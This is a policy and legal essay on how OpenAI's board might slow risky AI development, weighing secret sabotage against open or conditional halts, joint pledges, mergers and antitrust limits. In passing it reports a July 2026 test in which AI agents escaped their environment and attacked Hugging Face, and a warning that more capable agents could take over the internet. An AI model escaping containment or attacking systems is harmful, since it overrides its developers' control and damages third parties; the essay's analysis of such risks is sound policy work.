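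Courts can also undo a decision that a director won by deception. Before a November 2019 board meeting of the software company QLess, Alex Backer made statements that suggested he supported appointing a man named Grauman to the board. An independent director then resigned unexpectedly, which gave Backer a majority. At the meeting, he surprised the other directors with a secret plan to dismiss Grauman and secure his own control, according to the Delaware Supreme Court (2021). Reynolds, who writes about Delaware corporate law, says the court endorsed a ruling that invalidated the coup because Backer had actively deceived his colleagues. If a few OpenAI directors tricked the others into rejecting a contract, a judge might set that vote aside too.

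The law is less settled on whether directors may simply keep a colleague uninformed, as OpenAI's directors did when they planned to fire Sam Altman. Shearman's *OptimisCorp v. Waite* (2016) describes a case in which directors did not warn a chief executive, who was also on the board, that they might fire him. The trial judge found no breach of loyalty. The Delaware Supreme Court upheld the dismissal of the claims but did not accept all of the judge's reasoning. OpenAI's directors announced Altman's firing immediately, whereas a saboteur would have to keep deceiving her colleagues for as long as the plan lasted.

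Directors also owe stockholders honesty. In *Malone v. Brincat*, investors alleged that the directors of Mercury Finance had issued false accounts for years, costing the company about $2 billion in value. The Delaware Supreme Court held that directors who knowingly spread false information violate their duty if it harms the company or a stockholder, even when they are not asking stockholders to vote, as FindLaw's *Delaware Supreme Court Expands Directors’ Liability for “Misdisclosures”* reports.

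It is harder to say how much directors must disclose without being asked. Faegre Drinker's *The Duty of Disclosure* (2026) describes the duty as particularly important when directors seek stockholders' approval, and Dibadj calls it "painfully unclear" in the *Hastings Law Journal*. A director could therefore defend silence about her motives more easily than a false progress report. But investors and staff would keep asking why the next model was late, and she would eventually have to refuse to answer or mislead them.

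### Securities law

Federal securities law adds a risk of fraud claims. Rule 10b-5, its main anti-fraud provision, bans false statements and half-truths about facts that matter to people buying or selling shares. The rule covers private companies too, so it already applies to OpenAI, even though Altman has ruled out a stock market listing before 2027. SmartAsset's *OpenAI Stock IPO* cites a Bloomberg report that OpenAI raised about $11 billion in early November at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. If directors let the company sell shares by promoting its next model while they secretly made sure the model would fail, the buyers would have good grounds to sue.

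Listing increases the danger. A public company must report regularly to investors. If it misleads them, they can often sue as a group even if most of them never read the false statement, because courts presume that the statement affected the share price. Anthropic has faced this risk since November. It had warned investors that pauses in training could delay revenue and leave it behind competitors, NDTV reported. On the first day of trading, Dario Amodei promised to take "as long as is necessary" to be confident its systems were safe, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Anyone who bought shares after that would struggle to claim that an open delay had misled them.

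These warnings would not protect a board that was secretly slowing the company. Courts have found disclosures misleading when they described a risk as only possible after it had already happened. A good motive would not help either. The law firm Sheppard Mullin quotes a Delaware ruling that a director can't act loyally by causing the corporation to break the law.

OpenAI may face closer scrutiny on this point before it goes public. EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 50 nonprofits, has asked the securities regulator to require full disclosure of the risks OpenAI's governance poses to investors, according to 中财网's *OpenAI IPO治理风险巨大 投资者警惕非营利控制* (2026). OpenAI can disclose that its board has the power to order a halt, but it can't disclose a plan to slow the work in secret without defeating the plan.

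### What secrecy does to the risk

In the model where only the first developer to reach a dangerous capability matters, secrecy removes race relief. Rivals who do not know that the company has slowed have no reason to take more care, so b′ equals b. If the company secretly ensures that it cannot win, the overall risk changes from s·a + (1 − s)·b to b. This lowers the risk only if a is greater than b, meaning the company is more dangerous than its rivals.

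The table compares secret slowing with an open halt for a company that has a 30% chance of being first and whose rivals' risk is 20%. It assumes an open halt would reduce the rivals' risk by a tenth, to 18%.

| Company's own risk | Risk of carrying on | After secret slowing | After an open halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 17% | 20% | 18% |
| 20% | 20% | 20% | 18% |
| 25% | 21.5% | 20% | 18% |

A careful company would do harm by slowing even slightly. If the company in the first row secretly cut its chance of being first from 30% to 20%, the overall risk would rise from 17% to 18%. If a badly chosen leader or a shortage of money also raised the risk from its own model from 10% to 15%, the overall risk would reach 19%.

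Rivals would eventually notice that the company's models were late, and might relax a little because they felt less threatened. But they would probably blame bad luck or poor management and expect the company to recover. They would not learn that its directors had found the work too dangerous, or that the company might extend its slowdown if its rivals slowed down too.

A board loses less by slowing the work in secret if every developer adds to the danger. In Gan's three-laboratory model, most of the benefit of one laboratory's near-halt comes from removing its own share of the danger, so a laboratory that slowed secretly would keep most of that benefit. Slowing secretly might even work better than an open halt if rivals would respond to an open halt by taking more risks.

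A company that is ahead is an exception, even when only the first developer matters. By slowing down, it can give everyone more time before the dangerous capability arrives, whether or not others know why it slowed. At the rate of safety progress in Gan's main example, the company in the table's first row would need a lead of about two months to be an exception, or a longer one if being ahead also improved its chance of winning.

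According to Moran (2026), in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*, Amodei has written that an extra "year or two" could greatly reduce the risk if developers used it to advance alignment. But he was calling for the whole industry to slow down openly, and people cannot easily use a delay they do not know about. Governments might even take the model's late arrival as a sign that AI was advancing more slowly than they had feared, and postpone their own precautions.

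### Whether the plan could stay secret

The strongest argument for secrecy is that an open order to slow down may fail. OpenAI's staff defeated the board in 2023 by threatening to leave together, and if a board halted the work openly, staff could rebuild it elsewhere with investors' money. A company that slows secretly keeps its researchers and chips occupied, so rivals can't use them.

In the table's last row, an open halt lowers the risk by 3.5 percentage points and secret slowing lowers it by 1.5. Suppose a failed attempt at either would leave the risk unchanged. A secret plan that was certain to work would then be better only if the open halt had less than about a 43% chance of success. After 2023, a board could reasonably think an open halt's chances were worse than that.

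But a secret plan would probably fail. It would need six of the Foundation's eleven directors for a majority, and most of the directors also sit on the Group's board, with colleagues who might not agree. The directors would probably need help from lawyers and finance staff too. If each person who knew had an independent 5% chance of revealing the plan in any year, six people would have about a 74% chance of keeping it secret for one year and a 54% chance for two. Fifty people would have about an 8% chance of keeping it secret for one year. These figures are illustrative, and people who would be ruined by discovery might keep quiet for longer.

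A lawsuit can also expose a secret plan that nobody leaks. Ilya Sutskever sent the directors his 2023 memo about Altman as a disappearing email, but two years later he had to answer questions about it under oath. Investors who sued over a failed model could demand the directors' messages and question the directors under oath too.

The company's own researchers might discover the sabotage first. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September, according to thezvi, and many people at any frontier developer are skilled at finding out why a project is failing. Even without knowing about the plan, they could report that the board kept refusing what the project needed. Executives could then find another way to pay for it, or the researchers could leave for a rival, which the directors had hoped to prevent.

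Discovery of a secret slowdown would also make an open halt harder. The SSC's power to block a release works best if staff believe its stated reasons, and they might now treat every safety warning as another pretext. Even cautious employees would lose trust in the board, because it would have deceived them too. Rivals would have reason to doubt any later halt, and investors in other developers might insist that mission-bound boards have less power.

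### Deceiving people for a public purpose

A defender of sabotage can argue that preventing a catastrophe matters more than honesty towards a company's staff and investors. People admire Oskar Schindler, whose arms factory produced almost no usable ammunition for Nazi Germany, and few would say he owed his customers an honest explanation. OpenAI's early investors also agreed that the mission would come before their returns. The defender would say that if the mission required the next model to fail, the directors would not be depriving those investors of anything they had been promised.

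A critic would reply that those investors agreed to risk their money for the mission, but not to let the directors lie to them about it. Employees who know that the board has halted a project can choose to stay or leave, but if the board deceives them, they may spend years on work that the directors intend to fail. Immanuel Kant argued that an action affecting other people's rights is unjust if it can succeed only when its principle stays secret. A plan to sabotage a company closely fits that description. Schindler's case also differs because he had no lawful way to stop the war, whereas OpenAI's directors can order a halt.

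The critic's other objection is that the directors may be wrong about the danger. If they halt the work openly and explain why, researchers and other developers can check their evidence and point out mistakes. Nobody can correct the reasoning behind a secret slowdown, so the board could destroy years of useful work because of an error that an outsider would have noticed quickly.

Slowing the work in secret can still be defended if the staff would defeat any open order, because the board's power to halt the company would then have little effect. This is a serious argument if the danger is extreme and the directors have already tried to act openly. By then, though, they may have lost their seats, as Helen Toner did, and colleagues would be watching those who remained for signs of obstruction. The directors could still act without deceiving anyone by taking their evidence to the attorneys general,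 who can enforce the charity's duties.

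## What could the board do short of closing the company?

OpenAI's board could block a release, halt dangerous work on stated conditions, join rivals in a halt, help or merge with a more careful developer, or sell its control and spend the money on safety. When the danger comes from the company's own work, a conditional halt is usually the best option. It lowers the danger, and the board can still end it, extend it, or offer to extend it if rivals slow down too. Selling control is the hardest step to reverse.

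| Option | Company's own risk | Effect on rivals | Board's power afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking a release | Less misuse by the public, but internal use continues | Little, beyond the chance to win customers | Unchanged |
| Conditional halt | Lower while the halt lasts | They may catch up, or follow if they trust the terms | Unchanged if enough staff stay |
| Joint halt | Lower while the agreement holds | Those that sign slow down | Limited by the agreement |
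| Assisting a careful rival | Ends with the company's own frontier work | One grows stronger and the rest fall behind | Whatever the rival agrees to |
| Merger | Passes to the combined company | One competitor fewer | Shared or lost |
| Selling control | Depends on the buyer | Little, unless grants pay for safety work they use | Lost |

### Blocking a release

Blocking a release is the least disruptive option. The company continues its research and keeps selling older models, so staff and investors have little reason to revolt, and the SSC can lift the block when the safeguards improve.

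The board could block a model's release, but the model could still do harm from inside the company. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, a law firm's guide to the legal problems of AI developers agreeing to slow down, describes a July 2026 test that led to an attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of the agents that escaped their test environment ran on an internal OpenAI research model. OpenAI had not released that model, so a block on releases would not have prevented the attack.

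Elon Musk has suggested that research is unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. If every developer did only that, the most capable models would exist only inside the companies, where staff could use them to build even more capable ones but outsiders could not study them. A board that blocks a release should therefore restrict internal use as well. Anthropic has recently paused the general release of new frontier models and postponed the full internal use of one model, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

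### A halt with conditions

A conditional halt needs a stated trigger, evidence that outsiders can check, and terms for restarting. For example, OpenAI's board could announce that the company will not start any training run above a certain size until two outside assessors confirm that its agents cannot reach the internet from the training environment.

If the halt requires proof of danger, inconclusive tests like Anthropic's may never trigger it. Requiring proof that particular safeguards work is safer, because uncertainty then delays the training run instead of permitting it.

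Outsiders also need enough access to check that proof. Christiano, who now sits on the SSC, wants the world to judge developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". METR's work at Anthropic is a step towards this. Six METR employees have desks, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can demand narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public. One weakness is that Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators.

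If the board pauses development, it should specify who decides whether the conditions for restarting have been met. Anthropic plans to begin training its next model in January 2027, and will wait longer if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety and security. Outsiders can check whether the company keeps to that date, but only the company decides whether its progress is satisfactory.

The board must also decide whether a halt expires or continues by default. Executives who oppose the halt can simply wait if it expires unless the directors renew it, but if it continues until the directors vote to end it, the executives have to persuade them that the safeguards work. Clear terms for ending the halt should also make a staff revolt less likely, because employees would know what they had to do to resume their work.

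### Stopping if the others stop

A board can instead promise to stop on the condition that its rivals do too. Suppose there are three developers. Each gains 3 by racing, but every developer that races adds danger that lowers the payoff of all three by 2.

| Number racing | Result for each that races | Result for each that stops |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −3 | – |
| 2 | −1 | −4 |
| 1 | 1 | −2 |
| 0 | – | 0 |

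A developer that stops alone goes from −3 to −4, so it has a selfish reason to keep racing. If all three can sign a pledge that binds nobody until everyone has signed, the first to sign loses nothing, because all three keep racing until the last signature. The last developer gets −3 if it refuses and 0 if it signs. Signing never leaves a developer worse off than refusing, provided the others keep their word.

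The developers may not keep the pledge. Once it binds, a developer that secretly resumes gets 1 instead of 0, so the pledge needs inspectors. It also fails if any one developer refuses to sign. The three could agree that two signatures are enough, and the two signers would then get −2 each, compared with −3 in a full race. But the third would get 1 by staying out and 0 by joining, so each developer would prefer to be the one that stays out.

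A mission-bound board might still have to stop development alone if its next model would be dangerous whatever its rivals did. In that case, it should not wait for them to sign an agreement before it stops. It could halt its riskiest work at once and offer to stop more if others signed.

### The promise to stop and assist

The OpenAI Charter promises that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project comes close to building AGI before we do", OpenAI will stop competing with that project and start assisting it. The Charter leaves the details to case-by-case agreements, but suggests "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger.

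Helping a careful rival can reduce the risk of catastrophe even when closing would increase it. The company in the first worked example has a 30% chance of being first and a 10% risk of catastrophe if it is. Suppose it has two rivals, each with a 35% chance of being first. The risk if the careful rival is first is 5%, and the risk if the careless one is first is 35%. The overall risk is then 17%. If the company closes and its rivals become equally likely to win, the risk rises to 20%. If it instead gives its staff and computers to the careful rival, and that rival's chance of winning rises to 65%, the risk falls to 15.5%. The help reduces the risk below 17% only if it raises the careful rival's chance above 60%.

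The promise is hard to apply because OpenAI has not defined its main terms. Nobody outside the company decides whether a rival is "value-aligned", and "assisting" could mean anything from sharing safety research to handing over all of OpenAI's computers. The two-year forecast is also a matter of judgment. Christiano cites an OpenAI prediction that AI might be able to fully automate AI research within 18 months. If rivals are within a few months of OpenAI, one of them might be close to AGI too, although automating research is not the same as outperforming people at most valuable work.

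OpenAI has never publicly invoked the promise or explained why not. The most likely reason is the condition "before we do", which would require OpenAI to concede that a rival was ahead in a race where the lead changes every few weeks. OpenAI would also have to concede that the rival was careful enough to deserve help. Its executives, staff and investors would all lose from these concessions, and no outside body can make them on OpenAI's behalf.

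### Merging with a more careful rival

A merger would be a concrete way to keep the promise, and OpenAI's directors briefly discussed one with Anthropic in November 2023. Merging could keep researchers and computers away from careless competitors. It would also remove the need for two companies to inspect each other when each fears the other will cheat on a halt. The combined company might have a longer lead over the next developer and could use the extra time for safety work.

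The benefit of a merger depends on whose practices the merged company keeps. In the example above, a merged company with a 65% chance of winning lowers the overall risk to 15.5% if it is as careful as the careful rival. If it keeps the first company's 10% risk, the overall risk rises to 18.75%. The merger lowers the overall risk only if the merged company's own risk is below about 7.3%.

A merger would also put more power in fewer hands. One board's mistake, or one flaw in a shared training method, would affect the work of both laboratories, and neither could learn from the other's different choices. OpenAI itself cites preventing a concentration of power as a reason to value competition. Regulators would probably resist a merger too. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* says OpenAI and Anthropic dominate progress at the frontier. David Sacks, an adviser to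 President Trump, has already accused the two of forming a duopoly, according to Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir*.

Even if a merger were approved, the OpenAI Foundation could lose its say over safety and receive only shares in return. To keep that say, it would need to negotiate a right to appoint directors or block releases at the new company, where Anthropic's founders and the Long-Term Benefit Trust would have their own claims to control.

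### Selling control

Nonprofit lawyers discussed an outright sale in 2024, when OpenAI wanted to turn the nonprofit into a separate grant-maker. Rose Chan Loui doubted that any sum could fully replace control, but she thought the board might have lost it in practice after failing to remove Altman. If so, the best remaining option might be to get as much money as possible and spend it on safety. She wanted part of the payment in cash, because a foundation that holds only shares it cannot sell may have to wait years to make large grants.

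The main objection is that money may not achieve what a veto can. A foundation can pay for safety research, but it can't make a developer use the results or hold back a model. Research groups also need time to hire and train people, so they could not spend tens of billions of dollars well at short notice. The most important decisions about AI may come before they can put the money to good use.

If the company in the first worked example became as dangerous as its rivals under a new owner, the overall risk would rise from 17% to 20%. The foundation's grants would then have to cut the danger from every developer by 15% just to undo the effect of the sale.

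Since the 2025 restructuring, the Foundation could in principle keep the special shares that give it control and sell ordinary shares to pay for safety work. The sale would also reduce its directors' financial reason to keep the company racing its competitors. Selling the special shares would end most of the protections that the attorneys general obtained, and a later board could hardly buy those shares back if the new owner turned out to be reckless.

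### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

The most prominent plan for slowing down without stopping comes from Dario Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). On 12 September 2026, he argued that developers should improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. He wrote that AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer because AI systems were helping to build their successors. He also feared that within 6 to 12 months, a group of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over the whole internet.

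He was explicit that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He proposed three steps:

1. Every frontier developer gives outside evaluators lasting access like that of an employee, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress, with government help where the law requires it.
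3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed itself only to the first. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) objected that this commitment lets others watch Anthropic but does not slow it down, and that every step that would slow it depended on someone else.

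Altman agreed that the industry should pace frontier AI development and promised to admit evaluators too. Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither Altman's reply nor Musk's endorsed the whole plan. Alberto writes that Trump rejected a slowdown and that the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, called the proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development.

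The first step has made the most progress. METR's team is working inside Anthropic, and the four organisations that OpenAI agreed to admit have also started work, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, welcomes this but thinks neither company has given the full employee-like access it promised, partly because both want to protect their intellectual property.

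The second step has produced no public agreement on the speed of development. The developers' accord with Trump concerns oversight, not speed, and has no means of enforcement, according to AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*. METR found that Anthropic's own development had sped up, and it was already gathering the evidence when Amodei published his call to slow down, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). On the third step, the United States and China have arranged a channel for reporting AI incidents, but this is far from a limit on development.

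In November Amodei went further, combining Anthropic's six-week training delay with proposals for American law. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), developers would have to assess a frontier model's risks before training it, using it internally or releasing it. They would also have to admit independent evaluators and meet safety standards that depend on a model's capability. Amodei wants developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build its successor. Regulators could extend that wait, and states could pass stricter laws.

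Amodei still rejects a general pause because he fears authoritarian states would build AI first, values the technology's benefits, and believes it can be made safe. thezvi wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if every relevant party joined. A worldwide pause would address the first reason but not the other two. A board that offers to stop if others stop should ask rivals the same question, since a developer that opposes even a universal pause will not accept the offer.

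### Whether rivals may agree to slow down

The Sherman Act, the main American competition law, forbids agreements between companies that unreasonably restrain trade. A board that halts its own company has made no agreement with a competitor. A joint halt with competitors is riskier, because a court could see it as an agreement to restrict output. If the agreement's only purpose is to limit production, a court will treat it as illegal without weighing its benefits. Otherwise the court applies the "rule of reason" and compares the agreement's benefits for competition with its harms.

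Holland & Knight think even a compelling safety justification is unlikely to save an agreement of the first kind. They suggest that a court would see a big difference between a promise to slow down together and a plan to fund safety research jointly while each company sets its own timetable. The pledge in the three-developer example is therefore about the hardest kind to defend, because its purpose is to make everyone stop.

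Some competition lawyers are more optimistic. Clubic reports that David Lawrence, a former policy director in the Justice Department's antitrust division, believes agreements to prevent a catastrophe increase output and are lawful. John Bergmayer of the campaign group Public Knowledge thinks developers have weakened their own case by talking about slowing down, when they could have presented any delay as a consequence of shared safety procedures. Even a shared standard can cause legal trouble if it discourages companies from exceeding it. European regulators fined carmakers about $1 billion after the companies worked together on cleaner engines and then agreed not to exceed the legal requirements.

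Amodei asked the government for a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations. By early October, AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown, according to Koenig (2026), *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want both an exemption and new regulation, because the two together could shut out new competitors. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* makes a similar charge against Anthropic. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* reports that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief lobbyist, saw no need for a waiver just to talk about safety, which OpenAI was already doing with Anthropic and Google.

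Under antitrust law, AI developers can more easily defend discussing safety with each other than agreeing on how fast to develop. In 2014 the federal competition authorities said that companies could generally share technical information about cyber threats, but Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* explains that this does not settle whether they may coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases. A law that imposed the same limits on every developer would avoid the problem, since the companies would not need an agreement. Until Congress passes one, a board that wants a joint halt can ask the Justice Department for a business review, in which officials say whether they expect to challenge a proposed agreement. Stanley Woodward, who heads the department's antitrust division, has said that any frontier laboratory with a concern "would get a meeting".
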